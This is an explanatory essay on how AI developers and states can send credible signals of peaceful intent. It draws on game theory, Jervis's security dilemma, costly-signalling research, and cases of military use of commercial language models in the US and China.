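# How AI developers and states can signal peaceful intentions and limit fears of an AI arms race

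## Why developers and states struggle to coordinate, and what makes a signal believable

General-purpose AI can do many civilian and military tasks with little or no change. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in the software of a foreign power grid, and a model that summarises contracts can summarise intercepted messages. Developers, meaning the companies and public bodies that build such models, sell them mostly for ordinary business use. A foreign government cannot easily tell whether the models are also being used for military or intelligence work. If it assumes they are and speeds up its own AI programme, the developer's country has a reason to speed up too, and the two can end up in an arms race that neither wanted.

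Social scientists call this a coordination problem, in which every party would gain if all acted alike, but none can rely on the others to do so. One solution is for a party to signal its intentions through statements or actions, but a party with hostile plans has good reason to send the same peaceful message. Political scientists studied this difficulty for decades, mostly in the context of wars and nuclear crises, before anyone applied their work to AI.

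### What developers and governments fear

Developers fear each other because a company that holds back a product, or spends months on extra tests, may lose customers to one that does not. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that private companies lead at the frontier of AI, so commercial incentives will do much to shape how AI capabilities develop and spread.

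They also have reason to fear the government of the country where they are headquartered. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred everyone except US nationals, including foreign employees of American companies, from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In a separate dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that third parties stop doing business with Anthropic. Several defence contractors began to switch suppliers even though the relevant statutes did not authorise so broad a demand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is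 a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

According to CNAS, Washington wants useful applications of AI, little misuse, systems that people can control, and a lead over other countries. These aims can conflict, since a delay that makes a system safer may also shrink the lead. Private firms also drive much of the innovation, and their interests may diverge from those of the state that hosts them, according to *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

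A rival government sees an AI company and its home state together, and fears what the state could do with the company's work. Its most extreme fear is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers the case of "superintelligence", AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task. It argues that if such a system could disable the nuclear forces that now deter an attack, a nuclear-armed rival might strike the data centres and chip factories used to build the system before it was finished.

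This arrangement weakens any promise a developer makes to a foreign government, because even a developer that sincerely intends peaceful use may not have the final say. The June ban showed that Washington could change, almost overnight, who may use an American model.

### The trust dilemma

A simplified version of the problem has two countries, A and B, each of which can either restrain its AI programme or race. The table gives illustrative scores for A's outcomes, and B's scores mirror them.

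| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

A likes mutual restraint best. If A races while its rival holds back, A gains a lead but also takes on the expense and danger of a hurried programme, so this outcome scores only 3. If both race, each gets 2. A does worst if it is the only one to hold back.

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each side prefers mutual restraint to winning a race, but would rather race than be the only one restrained. An older name is the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that Jervis (1978) uses to introduce the problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well. If one of them chases a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but one who doubts that the others will stay will chase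 the rabbit.

So should A restrain itself? That depends on how sure it is of B. Let *p* be the probability that B restrains:

- Restraint is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* to A.
- Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Restraint is at least as good as racing for A when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3, which means A must be at least two-thirds sure that B will hold back. Two countries that both prefer peace to victory will therefore race if each is only 60% sure that the other will hold back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable once they arise, because each country does best by doing what its rival does.

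The threshold depends heavily on how bad the outcome is for a country that restrains itself alone. If that country would lose its independence as well as its market share, and its payoff is therefore −6 instead of 0, the same calculation requires *p* ≥ 8/9. Jervis gives the example of a hunter who will starve if he misses one meal, and who is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions a good deal. Fear of a decisive strategic advantage similarly raises the trust that restraint requires, without changing anybody's preference for peace.

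Now put the 0 back and change the 3 to a 5, so that A would rather win a race than share in restraint. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. A races however much it trusts B. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance does no good in it, because a guarantee that B will hold back only tells A that it can win. (Jervis notes that the two games become more alike if the players expect to meet again and again, since each can then punish the other later.)

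Much of the disagreement over AI races is about how much a country would gain by racing while its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would gain little. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as advocates of a race assume. They infer that even the winner would be in great danger, because the race could provoke a war, produce a system nobody can control, or give a few people at home enough power to end democratic government. Their illustrative scores for a country are 10 if both sides show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it shows restraint alone. With these scores, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. A leader who thinks a lead would be safe to hold will reject the scores, and no one can measure which side is right.

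Even on Katzke and Futerman's view, a government that prefers restraint may still build a superintelligent system. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of such a system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the government thinks a Chinese system would be as bad as a loss of control, it builds, even if it is neither greedy nor hostile. It would choose differently if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, so its decision depends mostly on what it expects China to do.

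Sometimes planners never consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author discussed what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both built, but not if neither did, and recommended building.

### The security dilemma

Unlike the countries in the game above, real governments often do not know what counts as racing. John Herz named this deeper problem the "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He wrote that groups, such as states, with no higher authority to protect them seek more power to be safe from the power of others. This makes the others less secure and compels them to "prepare for the worst", which leads the first groups to seek still more power.

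Jervis illustrates this problem with navies. Britain needed a fleet to protect its shipping, but any fleet able to do that could also threaten other countries' coasts, trade or colonies. When Germany built up its own navy before the First World War, the British saw it as a threat and tended to overlook that German trade was already vulnerable to British ships. Good intentions on one side could not solve the problem, because the same ships could be used to protect shipping or to attack.

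Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is the offence-defence balance, or whether it is easier to attack and take territory than to hold it. If a dollar spent on defence cancels more than a dollar spent on attack, states can answer each other's build-ups with smaller and smaller ones, and the competition settles down. If attack has the advantage, each state has a reason to strike early. Beliefs about the balance matter as much as the balance itself. In 1914 the European powers thought that whoever moved first would gain an overwhelming advantage, but trenches and machine guns turned out to favour the defender. Nobody can defend against nuclear weapons, but an attacker can expect to be destroyed in return, so Jervis treats their effect as equivalent to an advantage for the defence.

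Nobody has settled whether AI favours attack or defence. CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* argues that AI tools could favour defenders in computer security if as many defenders as possible get them. The superintelligence that Katzke and Futerman describe would strongly favour attack, because it would overcome nuclear deterrence. These claims concern different systems and different kinds of conflict, so they could both be true.

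Jervis's other variable is distinguishability, which for AI means how well an outsider can tell civilian or defensive uses from offensive military ones. He thought it mattered even more, because an advantage for the defence only softens the security dilemma, while a clear difference between defensive and offensive forces comes close to abolishing it. When the difference is clear, peaceful states can recognise each other by what they build and agree to ban the weapons that are useful for attack. They also get a warning, since an aggressor must first acquire offensive weapons, which usually takes time and is hard to hide.

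Diplomats between the world wars argued at length about whether offensive weapons could be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought that a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, replied that some cases were clear even if the line between the two was blurred. Jervis broadly agreed with Simon but recognized that some cases were hard. Anti-aircraft missiles, for example, look purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis's clearest example of a defensive weapon was a fortress, because it can keep an enemy out but cannot move.

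General-purpose AI does badly on this test. The owner of a model, unlike the owner of a fortress, can copy it, move it in minutes and put it to a new use with new instructions. Armed forces already buy commercial models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its abilities in computer security, and gave it to selected technology companies so that defenders could get a head start. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE at the University of Maryland, describes this episode, in which the same ability made the model both useful to defenders and dangerous. Jervis observed that a new railway alarms a neighbour more if it has no commercial use, since its builder must then want it for war. A large data centre nearly always has a commercial use, so it is less alarming than a missile silo, but building one also reveals very little about what the owner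 intends.

Katzke and Futerman disagree about the most advanced systems. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which would make an agreement easier to check. That is plausible for a closed government project, but much less so if the most capable systems grow out of products that companies sell to the public, and private companies have led so far.

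Another reason for caution about the whole framework is that not every rivalry comes from misperception. Gavin, in *Introduction*, an essay on Jervis's work, recalls his surprise on realising that Jervis had come to think the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. Some rivals arm because they misread each other, but others want incompatible things, and no reassurance will resolve that kind of conflict. A government that receives a peaceful signal has to work out which kind of rival sent it.

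### Cheap talk and belief

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make or break without penalty. "Our AI programme is purely peaceful" is cheap talk if nobody can check it and nothing happens to a speaker who lied. Many such statements are probably true, but honest and dishonest governments would both make them, so listeners can't use them to tell the two apart.

Suppose, for example, that a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be benign, meaning that it will restrain itself if it feels safe, or aggressive. The rival can signal that it is benign, for instance by opening a facility to inspectors. Benign states send this signal 90% of the time, while aggressive states send it 30% of the time because inspectors would interfere with their plans.

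Among 100 such rivals, 45 of the 50 benign ones send the signal, and so do 15 of the 50 aggressive ones. Since 45 of the 60 signals come from benign states, a government that receives one should raise its belief that the rival is benign from 50% to 75%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Only 5 benign states stay silent, compared with 35 aggressive ones, so if the rival sends no signal, that belief should fall to 12.5%.

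If 50 benign states and 50 aggressive states each send the signal 90% of the time, 45 of the 90 signals come from benign states. An observer who sees the signal should still put the chance that the sender is benign at 50%. A signal that both kinds of state are equally willing to send doesn't change this estimate, however warm or solemn it is, and even if the sender gives up a lot to send it.

In the trust dilemma, restraint was the better choice only when the chance that the rival would also hold back was above two-thirds. A government that sees a 50% chance that its rival is benign therefore races, while one that sees a 75% chance can hold back. The margin is thin, however, because a benign rival may still race out of fear. If the rival has a 75% chance of being benign, benign states must hold back at least eight times in nine for the overall chance of restraint to reach two-thirds. Each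 side therefore needs to be reassured, and to know that the other has been reassured too.

Suspicious governments need more evidence. If a government starts with a 20% belief that its rival is benign, the same signal raises that belief only to about 43%. A second, independent signal of equal strength raises it to about 69%, just past the threshold. Rivals with a long history of mistrust should therefore not expect one gesture to change much.

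### Four kinds of costly signal

Cost is the usual explanation for why an aggressive state would be less willing than a benign one to send a signal. A costly signal is a statement or act that disadvantages the sender, either immediately or if the sender breaks a promise. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to send one. They can tie their hands, by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for abandoning, or they can sink costs, by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. The idea of tying hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make its promises to allies believable (Reiter, 2025, *Introduction*).

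Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that Fearon's two types of signal differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on the sender's later conduct. A sunk cost falls immediately, whatever the sender does later, while the cost of tied hands falls later and only if the sender breaks its word. Quek added the other two combinations, called installment costs and reducible costs. The CSET report applies all four types to AI.

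| Kind of signal | When the price falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a broken promise triggers it | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in test facilities |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
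| Reducible cost | At once | Yes: the sender can recover it by behaving as promised | Investment in more interpretable models, work on standards for AI investment |

Tying hands is attractive because a sender is penalized only if it breaks its commitment. It therefore works only if others can detect a violation and someone can impose the penalty, whether voters, customers, courts or other states. If no one can find out whether a developer has broken a commitment to keep its model out of weapons, making that commitment public does not make it more believable.

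A sunk cost is paid up front, so the recipient does not have to wait to see whether the sender keeps its word. But a large expense signals peaceful intent only if an aggressive state would find it harder to bear than a benign one would. CSET's example of test facilities shows the difficulty, because a state that wants reliable weapons would build them too. Licensing rules meet this condition better if they bind the armed forces as well as private companies.

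Installment costs are the continuing costs of keeping a commitment. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad. Construction is a sunk cost, but guarding and staffing the base goes on for years, and Quek puts the upkeep of one NATO base at roughly $260 million a year. Data centre inspections would similarly impose a burden every year. However, a sender can often stop paying installment costs, and Quek notes that these signals may need tied hands to support them, such as a treaty that imposes penalties for expelling the inspectors.

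Reducible costs are the hardest to picture. In Quek's crisis examples, a state bears an early cost that makes its later threat easier to carry out. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantanamo, which would have lowered the human toll of a war and so made the threat of one more believable. A promise of peace instead needs an expense that the sender recovers by staying peaceful. CSET's example is investment in interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. A developer might earn that money back from hospitals or banks that have to explain their decisions. This signal has a weakness too, because an army would also want to know why its targeting system chose a target.

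Real signals usually combine these kinds. Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba required ships and money immediately, would have kept requiring both for months, and exposed him to public criticism if he backed down. A national AI testing institute could likewise combine a building, an annual budget and a public pledge to publish results. Separating the parts is useful mainly because they fail in different ways.

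### Do costly signals work?

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each saw one kind of signal with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then judged how likely X was to carry out its threat. At a cost of 10, all four kinds made the threat more believable than a signal with no cost. At a cost of 2, only the reducible kind did.

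If that result carries over to AI, small gestures such as a modest grant or an easily revised code of conduct may achieve nothing unless the sender can recover what it gave up through good behaviour. But the experiment tested only how members of the public judged threats by imaginary countries. Peaceful promises may work differently, since a state that breaks one can gain a head start before anybody notices.

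Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that tying hands and sinking costs both affected how resolved a state seemed to them. The legislators differed widely in how credible they found the signals, and the differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. Two ministers in the same foreign capital can therefore receive the same signal and disagree about the 90% and 30% in the worked example.

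Historical support is weaker. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen crises between great powers, which found little evidence that fear of punishment by the public at home was crucial in any of them. In an earlier laboratory game that Quek ran, players who meant to stand firm did sink costs more often, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory, their opponents were just as likely to give way without the signal as with it.

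Companies and governments send signals about AI at the same time, a difficulty that Cold War signalling mostly lacked. The CSET report finds that matching messages from the two can strengthen a commitment, but that companies may judge costs differently from governments and that some signals are accidental. For example, a company might delay a model for commercial reasons, and foreign officials might mistake the delay for a diplomatic gesture or a sign that the army has taken over the model. Openness also carries risks, because the evidence that would reassure a rival about a system may also show the rival how to copy or attack it.

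Signals can also lose credibility over time. Jervis warned that leaders cannot bind "themselves and their successors to the same path", however sincere they are today. A sunk cost from the last government reveals little about the next one. An inspection scheme lasts only as long as someone funds it, and a president who won office by opposing a public pledge may face no penalty for breaking it. A large shift in power can also make a promise less credible, since a state that gains overwhelming superiority may no longer need to care about the consequences of breaking its word.

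## Commercial language models in defence work

On 14 July 2025 the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four leading developers of language models (AI systems that read and write text). The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision, for warfighting, intelligence and office work. The department called its approach "commercial-first", meaning it would start with technology the companies already sold.

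OpenAI and the Pentagon described the same contract differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote that its award would help transform the department's "administrative operations", citing health care for military families, data on purchases, and cyber defence. The Pentagon wrote of "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains" in its contract notice, which the contract-tracking site HigherGov reproduces. An OpenAI official added, in Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), that company policy prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. These statements could all be true, but a foreign analyst who read only one would get the wrong picture.

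The contract values are also hard to interpret. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million of OpenAI's $200 million. In March 2026 HigherGov still listed only about $2.0 million, although the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. An analyst who relied on the $200 million figure would therefore have overestimated spending on this agreement a hundredfold. The smaller figure could also mislead, because it excludes the Pentagon's work under other agreements. Anthropic, for example, reported that its model Claude already ran on classified networks through Palantir, a defence software company. The Pentagon's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.3 million users within five months of its launch, according to DW.

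Even a full list of tasks might leave room for disagreement about what the models are for. Breaking Defense reports that the US Army used generative AI to turn presidential orders for aid to Ukraine into entries in a system that tracks exactly which equipment to send. Russia would see this paperwork as part of the supply of weapons to its enemy.

### Chinese military use of commercial models

Chinese military researchers have also adapted commercial models, including American ones. In a June 2024 paper, six researchers described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Some of them worked for the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They built ChatBIT on Llama 2, from the American company Meta, according to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Llama is an open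 model, which means Meta publishes its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and others can download and alter them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, or trained it further for a particular purpose, on 100,000 records of military dialogue.

Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said it had not authorised any use by the PLA. But it had few ways to enforce those terms once the model was public. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice-president, called the military training data "a drop in the ocean" compared with what most models are trained on. Meta had an interest in playing the episode down, but the number of records was small.

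Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen, from its rival Alibaba. That year, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out combat-support operations autonomously. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify that claim or establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed existed.

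The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. That may be right, but the tenders alone are not enough to prove it. DeepSeek, like Meta, releases open models, which an army can use without the developer's help or consent. PLA use of DeepSeek's models is therefore not enough to make the company a willing supplier, any more than PLA use of Llama makes Meta one.

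*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, covering fields from command and intelligence to targeting. In separate 2026 work on such requests, CSET researchers concluded that the Chinese military was "actively adopting" commercial language models. Also in 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives cited a PLA notice of 10 July that specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the notice called for support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees did not identify any live operation that used the model.

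American developers can contribute to Chinese military AI even if they keep their weights secret. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. These users ask questions and receive answers, so they look much like other customers to a developer.

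Most of this evidence concerns what Chinese units wanted to buy or hoped to build. A government may also choose what foreigners get to read. Colville warns in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* that the public release of a journal article on military AI by researchers from the Chinese military's Joint Staff could be deliberate signalling or misdirection.

Even if all these documents were accurate, they would be weak evidence about intentions, because nearly every large military has a use for language models. If 95% of peaceful governments and 99% of aggressive ones would buy them, an observer who starts with a 50% belief that a government is aggressive should raise it only to 51% after learning of a purchase. The details of a purchase can be more informative. The observer should raise the estimate more for a request for "intelligent attack" than for a request for office software,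 though perhaps not by much, since armies that only want to defend their networks also practise attacking them.

### Where civilian and military uses look alike

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) offers a framework for identifying where civilian and military AI become hard to tell apart. Hickey wrote it at OpenAI, a year before the company won its Pentagon contract. He argues that observers can't apply Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons to general-purpose AI until they have worked out whether a capability is military at all. Asking whether a computer chip is offensive or defensive, for example, makes little sense.

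He divides the life of a model into four parts, which can overlap in practice.

| Part | How well an outsider can tell civilian from military | What Hickey proposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Algorithms: very low. Data: low. Computing power: low to medium | Share information between developers and between governments; track computing power |
| **Capabilities** | Falls as models become more general, learn more about sensitive fields, or become harder to predict | Test models for military uses; share the less sensitive results |
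| **Systems** | Hardware: high. Software: medium. Information environment: medium | Assess systems jointly; police misuse; limit weapons platforms; help analysts with AI |
| **Deployment** | Rises if civilian and military versions differ; falls if civilian progress carries over to military use | Agree red lines; share testing practices, particularly among allies; set rules for military use |

Of the inputs to AI, computing power is the one outsiders have the best chance of monitoring, because it depends on large physical objects. Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to produce leading-edge chips, so governments can trace them fairly well. Satellites and sensors could also detect the electricity and water that training a very large model uses, and the heat it gives off. This would show that somebody was training a model, but not why, since the same computers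 could simulate the climate or a military campaign.

The data and algorithms are harder to inspect. Developers first train a model on a vast general collection of text and images, which reveals little about its eventual use, and then fine-tune it on a smaller collection that reveals more. Algorithms are the least promising to inspect, because developers guard the details and a finished model fits into files small enough to move unnoticed.

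Hickey expected most military systems, except those used for research, to run on older, sturdier chips, which would help outsiders tell them apart from civilian systems. Reuters later found 35 patent applications from Chinese military-linked universities that referred to Nvidia's A100, an advanced chip that the United States no longer allows to be sold to China. These were research projects, so they fit Hickey's exception, but they also show how much military work could count as research.

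The problem gets worse as models' capabilities advance. A self-driving car's software can do only one job, but a model capable of long-term planning is useful to both a retailer and a general staff. Developers also cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, so they have to test it. They often test civilian uses openly, but armed forces usually test in secret. Hickey therefore wants researchers to develop tests for military abilities and governments to share some of the results. He concedes that a government would probably withhold a result showing that its model could track mobile nuclear launchers, which is the kind of result a rival would most want to see.

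A model becomes easier to identify once someone connects it to specialised equipment. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan to deploy Aegis, a missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do little against Russia's long-range ones. Hickey explains that these limits helped the United States show that it was worried about Iran, not Russia. A more general AI system might also learn to predict the paths of long-range missiles, although it would still need different interceptors to hit them.

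Software that runs without special hardware is harder to classify as civilian or military, because that depends on who uses it. An outsider may not know who the users are.

On deployment, Hickey asks how much of each civilian advance carries over to military use. If a 10% improvement in civilian ability brings a 1% improvement in military ability, the ratio is 0.1, and a rival need not worry much about better chatbots. At a ratio of 0.9, the rival has reason to treat each commercial release as a military advance.

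In 2024 he thought the ratio was low because models were too unreliable for many military settings. American forces had similar doubts, and that autumn the Marine Corps told its personnel to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", according to Breaking Defense. Contracts and tenders since then show that armed forces have become much more willing to use commercial models, but not how much the ratio has risen, because a million people can use a chatbot for reports without making an army better at fighting.

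To make military use easier to distinguish, Hickey looks to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty worked because each side could recognise the missiles it covered, and inspectors could count them and watch their destruction. Hickey suggests a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", under which states would test each other's models, perhaps starting among allies. He also favours limiting weapons platforms over limiting models, because weapons are easier to see and models have so many economic uses.

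That preference would suit a company that sells models, but the reasoning behind it is sound. It is incomplete, however, because much military AI needs no weapons platform. A limit on drones or missiles would not cover the DeepSeek model that the PLA wanted for its cyber range, or the Claude models that American analysts used on classified networks.

### One model, three uses

If a defence ministry downloads an open model that can handle text and images, the download itself reveals almost nothing to outsiders. Thousands of companies may have downloaded the same files, and the developer may not know that the ministry did too.

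The ministry first fine-tunes the model for logistics using records of spare parts, warehouses and delivery times. Hickey notes that software tuned for commercial logistics can be adapted to military supply chains. Fine-tuning takes far less data than the original training, so the ministry doesn't need a large new data centre that satellites could spot. A foreign observer might find a tender for the software, or notice later that supplies arrive faster. Neither would show whether the ministry was preparing for an invasion or for something peaceful, such as earthquake relief or an audit.

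Next, the ministry wants summaries of intelligence reports. It can train the model on old reports, or leave the weights unchanged and give it access to new files. Patents sometimes reveal part of such plans. Recorded Future (2025) describes an application from a Chinese state-owned defence institute, filed in December 2024, for a military language model trained on information from spies, intercepted signals and satellite imagery, among other sources. An inspector who saw that training data would know that the model had a military purpose, but such data is among the most secret a state owns, so inspectors are unlikely to see it. This step may be even harder to see from the outside than logistics, because it happens on a closed network and doesn't involve moving trucks.

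Finally, the ministry fine-tunes the model on labelled satellite images to identify targets. Hickey describes how a model with a general ability to recognise objects could learn to detect an adversary's missile movements. The training would still be hard to see, but a working targeting system needs sensors, communications links and usually weapons, and the ministry has to test these parts together. Observers could watch the drones fly or the vehicles manoeuvre, but they could not easily confirm which model was on board, and the ministry could replace it with a software update after they left.

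They could also misread what they saw. A model that finds mobile missile launchers could be used to guide a first strike, but also to warn of an attack or check that a rival was keeping to a treaty. Hickey himself recommends using AI to analyse satellite images for treaty verification.

The evidence becomes clearer as the model gets closer to a weapon, but other states then have less time to respond. This weakens the early warning that Jervis expected from distinguishable weapons, because a state with a capable civilian model has already done the slowest and most expensive part of the AI work. It may still need years to build the drones and missiles, so other states would get some warning, but almost all of it would come from the hardware.

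### Who controls a private model?

Outsiders who cannot tell what a model is for might judge it by who owns it. A private company that sells to hospitals and banks seems less threatening than an army laboratory. The June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 made that distinction less reassuring, because the US government controlled who could use the models without owning the company.

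Because the rule depended on nationality, other governments could also conclude that citizens of allied countries might lose access along with those of rivals. The quick reversal suggested that access depended on the administration's current view, which could change again.

The ban did not show that Washington could direct a private company's model to military use. Keeping foreigners away from a model is different from making its developer work on weapons, and a government might restrict a dangerous system for peaceful reasons. Anthropic had also shown some independence by refusing a Pentagon demand in a dispute over contract terms, even though its technology was supporting what it called "ongoing military planning, operations, or other critical missions". That refusal would be hard to explain if the company were simply an arm of the state. But a cautious foreign planner would probably give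 more weight to the government's power to intervene than to the company's willingness to resist.

A government that can withdraw a model from foreign users overnight might also be able to make the country's developers keep an international agreement, which could reassure other states. They would have less reason to fear that a company would ignore its government's promise, though they would worry more about how long the government itself would keep it.

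The administration could cut off Mythos 5 because Anthropic ran the model and could suspend it, but nobody can recall copies of Llama from Chinese laboratories or copies of DeepSeek from anywhere else. A government that fears another American cut-off therefore has a reason to prefer open models, including Chinese ones, or to fund its own models.

### Defence money beyond the United States and China

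Many governments had begun to look for alternatives before the June ban. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a Chatham House research paper, Bego (2026) finds that the United States and China still dominate AI development, but that the EU, Israel, South Korea, the UK and Ukraine are building their own industries in defence AI and in dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military applications. The war in Ukraine encouraged this by showing how much an army could do with cheap drones and commercial technology. Governments have since made it easier for ordinary technology companies to win defence contracts.

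Private investors have followed. By some estimates, defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for all of 2024. Bego puts all private defence investment in 2025 at more than $48 billion, including large deals for AI and drone companies. These figures include American firms, so smaller powers received less. Large American technology companies spent far more, over $300 billion in 2025, on data centres and other infrastructure. Defence money may help a smaller country develop a good targeting system or drone pilot, but it will not by itself pay for a rival to the most advanced general-purpose models.

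Defence work makes civilian companies harder to classify. Bego describes a range of dual-use AI. At one end are cloud services that also support military systems, and at the other is targeting software for drones, which an oil company might adapt to monitor remote installations. Commercial language models sit between these extremes, and armed forces increasingly build them into systems for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. Bego calls companies that tie themselves closely to their country's security goals "patriotic tech", and warns that these ties could increase distrust between countries and lead them to separate their technology industries further.

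A country may buy AI at home purely as a defence against being cut off by a foreign supplier, but its neighbours can see the purchase as the start of a military programme. This is another case of the security dilemma, with more participants and fewer neutral suppliers.

More participants also make mutual restraint harder. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a country needed to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. Suppose it faces five rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is below the threshold. This calculation is too pessimistic if a small power's programme threatens nobody, because the others could then keep holding back even if it did not. It is more realistic for cheap drones and cyber tools, which a small power can use to do serious damage without a leading model.

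## AlphaGo and China's 2017 AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. In May 2017 it beat China's best player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, China. Two months later the Chinese government published a national plan to make the country a world leader in AI. Although AlphaGo was a company's research project, Chinese military writers took it as evidence of American power. Many people in Washington took the plan, which was mostly about the economy, as a challenge to that power.

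### A board game and its military readers

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, built AlphaGo from neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Its "policy networks" chose moves, and its "value networks" estimated how good a position was. DeepMind trained them on games between human experts and games the program played against itself. AlphaGo could only play Go, but Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, expected people to apply the same techniques to other problems.

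Chinese censors banned websites from streaming the Wuzhen match live, perhaps because Google had left the Chinese market in 2010 over censorship and spying. But the PLA had already held high-level seminars on Lee's defeat, and the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of one workshop. Kania observes that the PLA's thinking about AI drew on a game rather than on other countries' wars, from which armies usually learn.

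Chinese writers compared playing Go to commanding an army. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) quotes one commentary as saying that "the board may be likened to the battlefield". If a program could out-plan the best human player, a similar one might advise a general, or eventually make decisions for him. Some writers expected a battlefield "singularity", a point when combat moves too fast for people to follow. An army that still needed a person to approve each decision would then be at a disadvantage. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, predicted a "profound military revolution" and warned that "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

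The comparison was loose. In Go, both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself any number of times, whereas a general has none of these advantages. Some Chinese writers recognised that AI was not "all powerful", but Kania also found a tendency towards "perhaps irrational enthusiasm". She found no official PLA strategy for AI at the time, so the most enthusiastic writers did not necessarily speak for the leadership.

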